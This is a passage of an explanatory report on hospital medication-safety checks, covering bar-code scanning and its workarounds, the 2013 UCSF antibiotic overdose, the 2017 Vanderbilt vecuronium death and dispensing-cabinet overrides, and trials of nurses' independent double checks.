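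The other studies that Shah and colleagues reviewed also generally found fewer errors after scanning was introduced. At one American hospital, errors fell from 8.0% to 3.4% of doses on medical and surgical wards but only from 11.0% to 9.9% in intensive care, a difference that chance could explain. Most of the improvement on the medical and surgical wards came from fewer missed doses, which were already uncommon in intensive care. Interruptions on those wards increased. On a London surgical ward that introduced scanning along with electronic ordering and automated cabinets, errors in non-intravenous doses fell from 7.0% to 4.3%. All five studies in the review scored zero for the comparability of their groups.

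*Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* (Mahmoud, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) summarises four systematic reviews, which suggest that bedside scanning reduces errors of drug, dose, patient and route but has little effect on timing errors. The results vary widely between hospitals. Most of the research is American, and American hospitals mostly supply drugs in single-dose packages. British wards tend to keep manufacturers' full packs and often use medicines that patients bring from home, which may have different codes from the hospital's own stock. A British hospital therefore can't assume that scanning will reduce errors as much as it has in American hospitals.

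### How often staff scan

Early compliance with scanning was poor. In June 2004, staff at 85 facilities of one American hospital company scanned 64% of wristbands and 86% of medication labels, according to a study that the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory cites.

The Leapfrog Group, an American nonprofit that grades hospitals on safety, now sets a much higher standard. Its *Factsheet: Bar Code Medication Administration* (2026) requires hospitals to have scanning in every unit on a specified list and to scan both the patient and the drug for 95% of bedside doses in those units. Hospitals must also adopt at least six of eight practices for preventing workarounds. Leapfrog's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026) reports that 47% of graded hospitals met the bar-code standard in 2018 and 93% in 2025.

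Hospitals have had more trouble using scanners properly than buying them. *Leapfrog: Hospitals aren't using medication safety technology effectively*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes an earlier Leapfrog report in which 97.8% of reporting hospitals had bedside scanning in at least one unit but only 30% fully met the standard for using it. The requirements have changed since then, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The 2026 grades also leave out 450 hospitals that did not take part in Leapfrog's recent surveys, and these may be worse at scanning.

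Individual units can have low scanning rates even when national figures are high. In *Efforts Used to Increase Nursing Barcode Scan Rates on a Burn Unit*, Thielges, Rogers and Thibodeau (2025) report that their unit's compliance was 58%, 33% and 50% in the first three months of 2024, after which they set each nurse the same 95% target. Mahmoud and colleagues report that use varies widely between wards at English hospitals, including one that introduced scanning in 2017.

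A 95% target also allows many unscanned doses. At the hospital that Poon and colleagues studied, 5% of the annual total would be about 295,000 doses. The unscanned doses may not be typical, since staff are more likely to skip a scan in an emergency.

Hard stops can push the rate higher. *A Quantifiable 3D Closed-Loop Framework for Controlled Substance Safety* (2026) describes a hospital where staff handling controlled drugs could not complete a step without the required scan, unless the system logged an exception. Over 90 days, they scanned the wristband in 3,305 of 3,311 cases (99.8%) and the drug in 3,304. But a scan rate only counts successful readings of a code and does not show where the code was.

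### Spare wristbands and other workarounds

A workaround is an unofficial way of completing a task without performing the check as designed. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied workarounds at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. Staff often keep these practices quiet, and no single method was likely to find them all, so the researchers combined five. They observed and shadowed nurses, interviewed staff and managers, attended meetings about the scanners, helped one hospital list the ways its process could fail, and analysed a month of override logs from four hospitals.

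The researchers identified 15 types of workaround. Seven omit a step, such as scanning the wristband. In one, the nurse records a dose before the patient has taken it. The other seven change how staff perform a step or add an unauthorised one.

In one unauthorised step, staff made extra copies of patients' wristband bar codes and attached them to doorjambs, carts, clipboards and supply rooms, or wore them on belt rings or as bangles on a sleeve. A nurse could then scan a patient's code without going near the patient, and the software would report a match even if she later gave the drug to somebody else.

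Some nurses also scanned one package several times, which is the bedside equivalent of scanning one dose per batch. For a dose of four 50 mg tablets in separate packages, the nurse is supposed to scan all four. If she scans the same package four times, the software counts 200 mg of the right drug, even though one of the other packages may contain a different strength or a similar-looking medicine.

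In the override logs, nurses bypassed the drug check for 10.3% of 307,698 doses and the patient check for 4.2% of 142,203 visits to give medication. These rates don't measure how often nurses used workarounds, because they include overrides for problems such as torn labels but miss workarounds such as scanning a spare wristband, which is logged as a normal scan. A hospital that monitors only its logs will not detect spare-wristband scans, and pressure to reach a 95% target could encourage them.

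Direct observation suggests that workarounds are far more common than overrides. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen et al., 2020) used data from disguised observation at four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016. Nurses used at least one workaround in 3,633 of 5,793 administrations (62.7%), according to the summary in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* (Eze, Marufu et al., 2025). The odds of a workaround were 3.6 times as high on the evening round as on the early morning one. The Dutch study's broad definition of a workaround probably explains some of the gap between 62.7% and the American override rates.

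Most of the reasons nurses entered in the American logs concerned equipment and labels. In 77% of the drug overrides with a usable explanation, nurses reported only that the code would not scan. Another 16% involved a missing or unreadable code on the drug. The most common reason for patient overrides was a missing or unreadable wristband, at 60%.

Koppel and colleagues found 31 probable causes of workarounds. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Batteries failed. Some computer carts did not fit through the door, so the warning appeared on a screen in the corridor while the nurse was with the patient. Some drug codes were hidden under a label reminding staff to scan them. A pharmacy might send two 20 mg tablets when the scanner would accept only a single 40 mg one. Scanning could also mean waking a sleeping patient or taking equipment into an isolation room. When a patient needs a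 drug and the check is slow, disruptive or impossible to complete, a workaround can seem to the nurse like the responsible choice.

Newer systems have not removed these pressures. *"I know I shouldn't but …" the inevitable tension of using workarounds to be a "good nurse"* (2025) describes nurses who left the computer in the corridor and memorised patients' details or the drugs they were about to give. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies in Drug Preparation and Administration in Hospital Settings* (2025) lists faulty codes, interruptions and poor fit with the way staff work among the continuing obstacles.

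Koppel and colleagues doubted that more rules would help, because nurses often had a practical reason for breaking the existing ones. They argued that "it should be easier to follow policy than work around it", which means fixing batteries, labels and carts as well as training staff. They did not measure harm from workarounds, but they found evidence that scanning was useful. Over a year at the four hospitals with override logs, staff apparently changed what they were doing in response to 23,828 mismatch warnings, nearly four for every 1,000 scans. Some of those warnings may have been spurious. Mahmoud and colleagues planned to sort real warnings from false ones by matching alert logs with what observers saw on the ward.

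### What a successful scan proves

A successful bedside scan proves that the code on a package matches a current order in the record linked to a wristband code. Staff usually take this to mean that the package matches the patient's order, which is reasonable if the wristband is on the right person and the nurse has scanned the package she is about to use. Even then, the scan does not prove that the patient will receive the right drug.

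The label may be wrong, as it was on the laxative labelled as hydrogen peroxide. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory cites 128 labelling errors linked to bedside scanning that hospitals reported to a national database in the summer of 2006. In 65 of them, one product's code was on a different product, and in another 29 the code was on the wrong strength of the right drug. One Pennsylvania pharmacy sent a correctly labelled syringe of vancomycin, an antibiotic, for a newborn, and it scanned correctly even though the concentration inside was wrong.

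The nurse may also pick up the wrong drug after scanning the right one. In another Pennsylvania case, a nurse correctly scanned sodium bicarbonate and the patient, then picked up a syringe of morphine and gave that instead. She discovered the mistake when she began to scan the morphine for its intended use. Scanning immediately before giving a drug leaves less time for a swap but does not rule one out.

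Finally, the scan relies on the order being correct. *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing* (2026) reports that pharmacists in a children's hospital said scanning saved time by replacing a colleague's manual check that they had the right medicine. A scanner may well be better than a colleague at comparing a label with an order, but a colleague may also notice that a dose is far too large for a child. A scanner that only looks for a match will accept that dose, as happened at UCSF in 2013, when a wrong order passed every scan.

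## The 2013 overdose at UCSF: a correct robot and a wrong order

In 2013 a 16-year-old boy at UCSF's children's hospital swallowed 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. A doctor had ordered that dose by mistake, and the hospital's robot and bedside scanner both handled her order correctly. Robert Wachter, a senior doctor at UCSF, interviewed the staff involved and told the story in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015). Other published accounts mostly rely on his.

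### How one tablet became 38½

The boy had NEMO deficiency syndrome, a rare genetic disease that causes repeated infections and bowel problems, and he was in hospital for a routine bowel examination. At home he took one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, twice a day. Wachter says in Lean Blog's interview *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015) that everybody knew this was the correct dose.

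The hospital's ordering program accepted a child's dose either in milligrams or in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Salber (2015), in *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, explains how the two got mixed up. A resident (a doctor in training) first entered the order in milligrams per kilogram. The pharmacist then told her to change it to a total of 160 mg. Such corrections are probably common, because a dose calculated from body weight rarely equals a whole tablet. She typed 160, meaning the total dose, but the program kept the unit from her first entry and recorded 160 mg for every kilogram the boy weighed.

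The drug's label, *SEPTRA Tablets*, lists 160 mg of trimethoprim, one of two active ingredients, in each double-strength tablet. None of these accounts gives the boy's weight, but 38½ tablets imply about 38.5 kg:

- What the resident meant: 160 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 1 tablet.
- What the program recorded: 160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg, and 6,160 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.5 tablets.

The two 160s cancel out, so the number of tablets equals the patient's weight in kilograms. The same mistake with a 60 kg patient would have produced an order for 60 tablets. The resident would have had to type about 4.2 to order one tablet with the unit still set to milligrams per kilogram.

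Designers call it a mode error when the same keystrokes have a different effect because of a setting the user hasn't noticed. An AI agent could make a similar mistake if it ordered through a tool that filled in a missing unit by default. The error happened while the resident was correcting the order at the pharmacist's request. When a check sends an order back, the new order needs checking as carefully as the first.

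### Two dismissed alerts and an approval

The software detected the overdose and showed one alert to the resident and another to the pharmacist, but both dismissed them. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) attributes the overdose to staff following the dose in the electronic record, but the same system had issued both alerts. The resident's colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019).

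In addition to its alerts, UCSF required a pediatric pharmacist to approve every medication order for the children's service before it reached a nurse, according to *The Digital Doctor*'s chapter *The Pharmacist*. This rule was stricter than the autoverification many American hospitals now use for some orders. But the pharmacist was sharing a room the size of a motor home with three colleagues and dealing with alerts on other orders. He was also expecting a corrected order for 160 mg, so the number 160 may not have looked out of place.

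### The robot, the nurse and the scan

The approved order went to a $7 million robot, which supplied the 38½ tablets. Wachter thinks that a technician pouring them from a jar would have stopped about halfway and asked the pharmacist what was going on. The surgeon who blogs as Skeptical Scalpel (2015) similarly argues in *The downsides of automating health care* that a pharmacist counting tablets 20 years earlier would probably have questioned the order. This is plausible but untestable, and paper orders had errors too.

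Technicians at UCSF still filled some orders by hand. The *Digital Doctor* chapter "The Robot" describes a technician reading labels and pouring tablets out of bottles in the same pharmacy where the pharmacists approved orders. Counting tablets by hand gave a person the chance to notice an absurd quantity. A hospital that replaces this work with a robot can lose a safety check it never listed. A safety case for the robot should therefore examine what people used to notice while doing the job.

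The robot filled the order exactly, so the overdose was not a dispensing error and would not have counted against its error-free record.

The tablets then reached a young nurse who was working on an unfamiliar floor. She thought the order was strange, but she knew a doctor and a pharmacist had approved it. She did not want to look foolish, did not feel entitled to stop the process, and believed the bar-code scanner would settle the question. When she scanned the first tablet, the software showed that she needed 38 more. Wachter says the bar code's job at this stage is to "defend the order".

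The boy might have objected himself, but his mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure. He swallowed the tablets one at a time. Staff discovered the mistake only later, when he became anxious and mildly confused and said he felt "numb all over". He then had a major seizure and spent about an extra week in intensive care, but survived.

### Checking execution and checking the order

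An execution check tests whether a person or machine followed the order. An order check compares the order with something outside it, such as the patient's weight, his usual dose or a safe maximum. A hospital needs both, because a patient gets the right treatment only if the order suits him and is carried out correctly, but the robot and the scanner could check only execution.

The nurse's doubt was about the order, so the scan could not resolve it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why:

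odds that the order is wrong after the scan = odds before the scan × P(scan passes if the order is wrong) ÷ P(scan passes if the order is right)

The software compares the tablets with whatever the order states, so the scan is equally likely to pass whether the order is right or wrong. Passing therefore doesn't change the odds that the order is wrong. If the nurse had thought before scanning that there was an even chance of a wrong order, she should still have thought so after scanning every tablet, and a second scanner would not have changed that.

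The doctor's and pharmacist's approvals were evidence that the order was correct, but weaker evidence than the nurse had reason to think, because both had dismissed an alert. A note on her screen about those dismissals would have been more useful than a successful scan. Hospital staff also knew the boy's usual dose, so software could have compared the new order with it and found that the new dose was 38.5 times as large.

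Wachter describes the case with the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each layer of protection has holes and an error reaches the patient when the holes line up. He counts five or six chances to catch this error. The model can make a process seem safer than it is if some of the layers included could never have stopped the error.

Suppose a wrong order has to pass six independent checks, each of which misses one wrong order in ten. Only one wrong order in a million would reach a patient. If two of the six check only that the order is carried out as written, they miss every wrong order, and one in 10,000 would reach a patient. If staff also dismiss nine out of ten valid alerts at two of the remaining checks, about one in 120 would. These miss rates are invented, and real checks are rarely independent, but the example shows why a safety case should state which errors each check can detect.

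### Why people dismiss alerts

Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings because most of them do not matter. According to PSNet, most of the alerts clinicians receive have no clinical importance and should be ignored, but clinicians may then dismiss the important ones too. If a warning about a 39-fold overdose looks the same as one about a slightly high dose, a busy pharmacist has to read both carefully to tell them apart.

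Wachter calls UCSF's alerts "unbelievably over-exuberant". PSNet cites studies of alerts elsewhere. Primary care clinicians in the US veterans' health system received more than 100 a day. Patient monitors in an academic hospital's 66 intensive care beds generated more than two million in a month. PSNet converts that to 187 per patient per day, but two million would be about 1,000 per bed per day. The lower figure may count only audible alarms. Monitor alarms are also different from warnings about drug orders.

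*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports that override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90% and warns that overriding can become automatic. But a high rate does not prove alert fatigue, because many of the overrides may be correct. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that stated how to measure alert fatigue, and that review used the number of alerts as a proxy. The paper recommends looking instead for a large and lasting fall, from a known baseline, in how often clinicians respond appropriately.

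They also argue that alert fatigue is a more likely explanation when clinicians override every type of alert at a similar rate. If the rates differ, clinicians may be reading the alerts and misjudging some of them. In one study they discuss, warnings about drug interactions had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate overall. Making the severity of the interaction clearer might help more than showing those warnings less often.

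*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) found a much lower override rate for one narrowly targeted alert, which warns about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how quickly they break the drugs down. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. The rate was 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology, and it showed no significant trend from 2020 to 2024.

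Most of the overrides involved patients who had taken this kind of painkiller before. Clinicians overrode 845 of 1,412 alerts for these patients (60%), but only 37 of 949 (4%) for everyone else. This looks more like judgement than habit, since a doctor may reasonably take into account that a patient has already tolerated a drug. The figures do not show whether those judgements were correct.

### Possible fixes and the evidence for them

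According to Skeptical Scalpel's summary, UCSF's investigation found several causes besides alert fatigue. The ordering program was too complex, the pharmacy was busy and prone to distractions, the nurse was on an unfamiliar floor, and the hospital's culture may have discouraged staff from questioning authority or the computer. The hospital fired nobody and decided to discuss the case openly. Wachter's interview does not describe changes to dose limits or alerts, or later measurements of errors, so it does not show which fixes worked.

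One possible fix is to make doctors retype an unusual dose to confirm it. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes a children's hospital system that requires this whenever a dose is outside the permitted range. Its designers preferred retyping to a box for entering a reason, because a doctor can have a good reason to exceed the range and still mistype the number. Retyping is a good defence against an extra zero, but the UCSF resident had typed the number she intended and would probably have typed 160 again. It would have been more useful if the program had required her to type the total dose, 6,160 mg, or the number of tablets.

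A hard limit on the total dose would not have depended on anybody reading a warning. The program could act as an interlock by calculating the total in milligrams, whatever unit the doctor had used, and refusing to send an order above the maximum. The limit could be high enough for unusual patients and still block a dose 38.5 times the intended one. It would not catch a wrong dose below the maximum, so a pharmacist would still need to review the order.

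Hospitals can also reduce the number of alerts. PSNet recommends removing unimportant ones, tailoring the rest to the patient, and interrupting clinicians only for severe risks. A programme in the veterans' health system that followed such principles and trained doctors to manage alerts reduced the number of alerts by a small but meaningful amount. That result does not show that fewer patients came to harm. Software companies have been reluctant to remove alerts, because a patient harmed after a warning was removed might sue.

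Wachter puts more emphasis on testing software with the people who will use it. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), he describes how Boeing's engineers sit behind pilots and watch them use a new cockpit for thousands of hours before its release. Similar tests with residents correcting children's orders might have revealed the unit problem before it reached a patient, especially if the tests included cases where a doctor had to switch between the two units.

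## The 2017 death at Vanderbilt: an override on a dispensing cabinet

On 26 December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, took a paralysing drug from a dispensing cabinet instead of a sedative. She injected it into Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient, who died the next day. Unlike the UCSF order, which was wrong but which the machines carried out correctly, the Vanderbilt order was right, and a pharmacist had approved it. Vaught, however, used an override that let her take a drug nobody had ordered.

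### From the order to the wrong vial

Murphey was in intensive care with bleeding in the brain. She was waiting for a full-body scan and, because she was claustrophobic, asked for something to calm her. A doctor ordered Versed, a sedative, at 2:47 pm, and a pharmacist verified the order at 2:49, according to the *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), an inspection report by CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. The drug should then have been available at the cabinet under Murphey's name.

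ISMP's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*, which reconstructs the event from the inspection report, explains why Vaught did not find Versed. The cabinet searched generic names by default, and Versed is a discontinued brand name for midazolam. Vaught, who was helping out on the ward while training a new nurse, typed "VE" into the search field under Murphey's name and got no results. She then switched to the override, typed "VE" again and, at 2:59, chose the first drug on the list, which was vecuronium.

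Vecuronium paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing, but leaves the patient conscious. Hospitals give it to patients on ventilators. A red box on the cabinet's screen warned Vaught that the drug should be for a "STAT" (immediate) order. The box appeared because she was using the override, so it probably looked much the same for any drug. The warning was about urgency, so it gave her no reason to think she had picked the wrong drug.

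The vial had better clues that it was the wrong drug: vecuronium is a powder, whereas Versed is a liquid, and the cap read "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT". Vaught noticed the powder, but turned the vial over to read the mixing instructions and never read the name on the front. She put the vial in a bag and wrote "Versed" on the bag.

Radiology had no bar-code scanning. A scan would have shown that Murphey had no order for vecuronium.

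Vaught gave the injection and left for another task. A technician had earlier told the ward that Murphey would need monitoring, but hospital policy did not specify how to monitor patients after they received a drug. Staff could see Murphey on a camera, but the picture was too poor to show whether she was breathing. A hospital transporter found her unresponsive, and the emergency call went out at 3:29, half an hour after the cabinet opened. Staff restarted her heart, but her brain had gone too long without oxygen.

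Monitoring could have caught the mistake even if everybody still believed the syringe held Versed (midazolam), because a device that measures blood oxygen does not depend on the label, the order or the nurse's beliefs about the drug. Midazolam can also suppress breathing, so Murphey would have needed monitoring even with the correct drug.

### Why cabinets have an override

Normally, the pharmacy's software makes a drug available at the cabinet only after a pharmacist has reviewed the order, as *Implement strategies to improve dispensing safety* describes. *Safe Medication Practices* (2007) recommends a live link between the software and the cabinet, with access limited to the list of drugs a pharmacist has reviewed for that patient. The cabinet is then an interlock that opens only with the pharmacist's approval.

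Hospitals allow an override because waiting for that approval can also kill a patient. Someone who stops breathing may need a tube in the windpipe at once, and staff may use a paralysing drug to insert it. Some small hospitals also have no pharmacist at night.

In March 2018, after Murphey's death, Vanderbilt removed vecuronium from the list of drugs available by override but kept rocuronium, another paralysing drug, on it. Its working group had decided that the danger of being without rocuronium in an emergency outweighed the benefit of restricting it. A safety case for a cabinet therefore has to consider deaths from delayed treatment as well as deaths from the wrong drug.

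### How often staff use overrides

Many overrides are not for emergencies. Paterson, Manning and Schmidt (2022), in *Automated dispensing cabinet overrides*, found that staff in one children's emergency department frequently used them for drugs that were not urgent, and could have avoided doing so. Nurses had used overrides to get almost two dozen drugs for Murphey in the days before her death, according to ISMP's *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022).

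*Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* attributes unnecessary overrides to confusion about when hospitals permit them, inconsistent procedures and queues at the cabinet. Nurses in a children's hospital system near Dallas reported using overrides during admissions to get drugs ready before patients needed them, according to American Nurse's *Successful implementation of a five-character override in automatic dispensing cabinets*. Like the spare wristbands in the bar-code studies, these overrides are workarounds for delay, but the cabinet permits them.

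Said, Joosub and colleagues note in *Analyzing override patterns in profiled automated dispensing cabinets* that there is no national standard for an acceptable override rate. One health system reported a rate of 0.78% for the first quarter of its 2022 financial year, according to Drug Topics' *toolkit to evaluates automated dispensing station overrides*. That met its goal of staying below 1%, but staff had linked only 32.5% of the overrides to a doctor's order. If the rate counts drug removals, 100,000 removals would include 780 overrides, about 530 of them with no linked order. Some of these may have had an order that nobody linked, since doctors often give instructions aloud in an emergency. The health system's target was to link 75% of overrides starting in the 2023 financial year.

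Override rates are hard to compare between hospitals because some cabinets in emergency departments and recovery units are not connected to patients' orders. American Nurse explains that taking a drug from one of these cabinets looks like an override. A low rate can also hide dangerous cases. A hospital with a 0.78% override rate could still allow a nurse to take vecuronium for a claustrophobic patient, so the rate needs to be broken down by drug and reason.

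### Longer searches

After Murphey's death, ISMP asked cabinet makers to require at least the first five letters of a drug's name, or enough letters to narrow the list to one drug. "VE" matches vecuronium, but with a five-letter minimum Vaught would have had to type "VERSE", which doesn't match vecuronium or any other likely generic name.

Kelman (2022), in *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away*, suggests that typing even three letters would probably have prevented the mistake, because "VER" rules out vecuronium. But "VER" also matches verapamil, a heart drug. *Minimize Med Errors With Safe ADC Use*, from Hospital Pharmacist's Letter, describes a later case in which an agitated COVID-19 patient received verapamil instead of Versed after an override. It does not give the number of letters typed, but five would have separated the two names. In another case, a nurse typed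 three letters and took ketorolac, a painkiller that can cause bleeding, instead of the anaesthetic ketamine. Kelman found seven mix-ups or near misses since Vaught's arrest in 2019 that followed searches of three letters or fewer, including another involving Versed and vecuronium. Hospitals don't have to report most of these errors, so there were probably many more.

The makers adopted the change slowly and let hospitals decline it. Omnicell added a five-letter search in 2020 but left it off by default, so its cabinets still accepted a single letter. BD, which makes the Pyxis cabinets, raised its default to three letters in 2019 and told Kelman that five would follow in 2022, with an option to turn it off. BD advertises one Pyxis model that lets hospitals set the search at three to five letters.

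Requiring more letters in a search can also delay getting the right drug. Ballad Health, a chain of 21 hospitals, turned on the five-letter search and found staff typing "morfine". Nurses in its emergency and operating rooms misspelled tranexamic acid, which helps blood clot, so often that the chain posted the correct spelling. A nurse near Atlanta told Kelman that she spent almost 20 minutes looking for Solu-Medrol, an anti-inflammatory drug, because she had left out the hyphen.

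The hospital system near Dallas tested the change before introducing it. Nurses on duty made simulated withdrawals using five letters, which took 11 seconds on average, and 65% needed no help with spelling. The rest tended to ask a colleague instead of using the printed list. The hospitals added common synonyms to the search and exempted anaesthesia carts, which hold few drugs and are open only to anaesthesia staff. The 11-second average is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about rare 20-minute searches, and the test did not measure wrong-drug errors.

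Showing brand and generic names together might have helped Vaught more than requiring a longer search term. Her first search failed even though the drug had been ordered and approved. If typing "VE" had brought up Versed under Murphey's name, she would have had no reason to use the override. ISMP also recommends showing both names.

### Restricted lists, better warnings and later review

ISMP wants hospitals to limit overrides to a handful of drugs and to keep paralysing drugs out of areas that do not routinely need them. Where they are needed, it prefers a sealed emergency kit. The Atlanta nurse similarly told Kelman that isolating the few most dangerous drugs would be better than making every drug harder to find. This would not prevent ordinary mix-ups, such as those between ketorolac and ketamine, but it would concentrate the inconvenience on the drugs most likely to kill if given by mistake.

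Locked pockets inside the cabinet would not have been enough to prevent the error. APhA's *embracing technology in hospital pharmacy* reports that 78.7% of American hospitals mostly use individually secured pockets with lids. These help prevent a nurse from taking a vial from the neighbouring compartment, but Vaught had selected the wrong drug, and Vanderbilt's cabinet dispensed it.

Vanderbilt made most of its changes to how it handled paralysing drugs in November 2018, after the federal inspection. Staff could no longer find these drugs on the override screen by typing their names. They had to type "PARA", for "paralyzing agent", which brought up only the four paralysing drugs. A nurse looking for Versed would be very unlikely to type that by accident. The hospital also wrapped the vials and added a warning that the drug stops breathing and the patient must be on a ventilator.

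This warning is much more specific than the red box about urgent orders. ISMP recommends going further by requiring the nurse to select a reason for taking the drug, with no option for "other", and to confirm that the patient is or will be on a ventilator. A nurse who thinks she is taking a mild sedative for an awake patient should find that question strange. But ISMP notes that many cabinets may be unable to refuse the drug based on the answer, so a nurse who clicks through without reading could still take it.

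Reviewing overrides afterwards is a slower safeguard. ISMP recommends that hospitals review overrides every day to check that each was appropriate and has a matching order, and look for patterns every month. Vanderbilt's plan called for monthly reports on overrides of paralysing drugs for three months, followed by periodic reviews. Neither schedule would have saved Murphey, who was in cardiac arrest within half an hour. But daily review might have shown how routine overrides had become on her ward before the fatal one.

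### The nurse's conviction

Vanderbilt fired Vaught, and the state took away her nursing licence. In March 2022, a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. According to KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error*, the judge sentenced her that May to three years' probation, and the court would erase the conviction if she completed it.

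Prosecutors argued that Vaught had ignored her training and a series of obvious warnings. She had not read the name on the vial, had mixed a powder although Versed is a liquid, and had walked away from the patient. ISMP, which strongly opposed the prosecution, quotes them as saying she was "driving with her eyes closed". The prosecutors denied that the hospital's systems were to blame, and argued that without scanning in radiology, nurses had to rely on the five rights. The argument is serious because reading the front of the vial would have taken seconds and needed no new technology.

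ISMP replies that the trial left out most of the causes. The jury heard little about the two-letter search, the obsolete brand name, the storage of vecuronium or the missing scanner. Similar "VE" mix-ups had happened elsewhere before 2017. When Vaught saw that the drug was a powder, she thought the hospital had bought a substitute because of a shortage. ISMP argues that she was not reckless, because recklessness means consciously disregarding a serious risk and she probably did not see one. This is a good answer to the original charge of reckless homicide, which the jury rejected, but a weaker answer to negligence, which generally covers risks that a person should have noticed but didn't.

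A cabinet that blocked overrides for vecuronium would have stopped Vaught at 2:59, since Murphey had no order for the drug. Vanderbilt made that change about two months after the death. One prosecutor nevertheless claimed that "nothing" would have stopped Vaught from killing Murphey with vecuronium. Vaught's carelessness and the cabinet's design were both causes, but a hospital can do more about the design, because it can't assume that every nurse will read every label.

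ISMP also warned that the verdict would discourage staff from reporting mistakes, because prosecutors had used Vaught's own admissions against her. It wrote within weeks of the verdict and had no figures on later reporting, but fear of punishment was already known to discourage it. But American Nurse reports that nurses at one children's hospital who had been frustrated by the five-letter search became grateful for it after the case was publicized.

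Vaught told Murphey's doctors about the mistake the same day. CMS found no record that the hospital had told the county medical examiner about it, as hospital policy required. According to WBIR's *Vanderbilt didn’t tell medical examiner about deadly medication error, feds say*, a Vanderbilt doctor apparently attributed the death to bleeding and called any medication error "hearsay". Federal inspectors arrived ten months later, after an anonymous tip.

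## Independent double checks by nurses and pharmacists

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a dangerous drug before a patient receives it. A second nurse at Vanderbilt would have seen the word "vecuronium" if she had picked up the vial and read the front, but she might also have missed the mistake if RaDonda Vaught had handed her a bag marked "Versed" and asked her to confirm it. Nurses on real wards rarely check separately. In simulations where they do, two nurses find more errors than one, but fewer than they would if each nurse's misses were independent of the other's.

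### What two checkers should find

Suppose two checkers each find a share p of the errors, and neither's chance of finding an error depends on whether the other finds it. The first misses a share 1 − p, and the second misses the same share of those, so together they find 1 − (1 − p)² of the errors. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) gives the example of checkers who each find 70% of errors. Two of them would find 91%, and three would find 97.3%.

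The formula applies to an independent double check, in which two people check the same item separately and neither knows the other's result. In a primed check, the second checker already knows the first person's answer. A medication safety officer quoted in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) explains that a nurse who asks a colleague "Can you check this morphine?" primes the colleague, while one who asks "What is this?" does not. People tend to see what they expect to see (confirmation bias). If the second checker always accepts the first one's answer, the pair finds only a share p of the errors, the same as one person.

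Halligan and colleagues examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts. All of them required double checks for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, and 78% required them for all children's medicines. Only 63% said the two checks must be independent, and only 26% explained how to do this or why it matters. Of the 48 medication safety officers at the trusts who answered the researchers' survey, 4% said practice always followed the policy.

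### Two simulation trials

The most direct test of independent checking is a randomised simulation trial that Johanna Westbrook led and discusses in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026). It involved 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In each of 41 two-hour simulations, a pair of nurses gave sets of medicines in which the researchers had planted errors. Each pair used single checks for some sets and independent double checks for others. The researchers randomised the order of the two methods and the sets used with each.

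The nurses gave 1,160 doses, with 640 opportunities to detect an error. Single checks found 66.3% of the errors (95% confidence interval 60.9% to 71.4%), and double checks found 77.7% (72.9% to 81.9%). After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 1.11 times as high with double checks (1.01 to 1.21). The raw percentages imply a ratio of 1.17, so the true gain may be closer to seven percentage points than to eleven. Double checks took about five minutes longer per set of medicines.

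If two nurses each found 66.3% of errors independently, together they would find 1 − 0.337², or about 89%. The observed gain was therefore about half of the predicted one. The same calculation for nurses with different amounts of experience gives very different results:

| Nurses' clinical experience | Single check | Double check, predicted by the formula | Double check, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
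| All | 66.3% | 88.6% | 77.7% |
| Less than five years | 73.0% | 92.7% | 67.0% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 86.5% | 82.5% |

(The predictions for the last two rows assume that both nurses in a pair had similar experience.)

Experienced nurses came within four points of the prediction, a gap that chance could easily explain. Early-career nurses showed no gain from double checks; their raw detection rate was lower with double checks than with single checks, but the two were almost equal after adjustment (ratio 0.98, 0.86 to 1.11). When checking alone, early-career nurses found more errors than experienced nurses did, perhaps because their training was fresher or checking had not yet become a habit.

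An earlier and much smaller trial also favoured double checks. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) tested 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses in a simulation. By one count, seven of the 21 pairs assigned to double checks found planted errors, compared with two of the 22 assigned to single checks. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time. Four of the single-check pairs double-checked anyway, which may have made the difference smaller. According to ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the benefit was clearer for a simple wrong-vial error than for an error in a weight-based dose.

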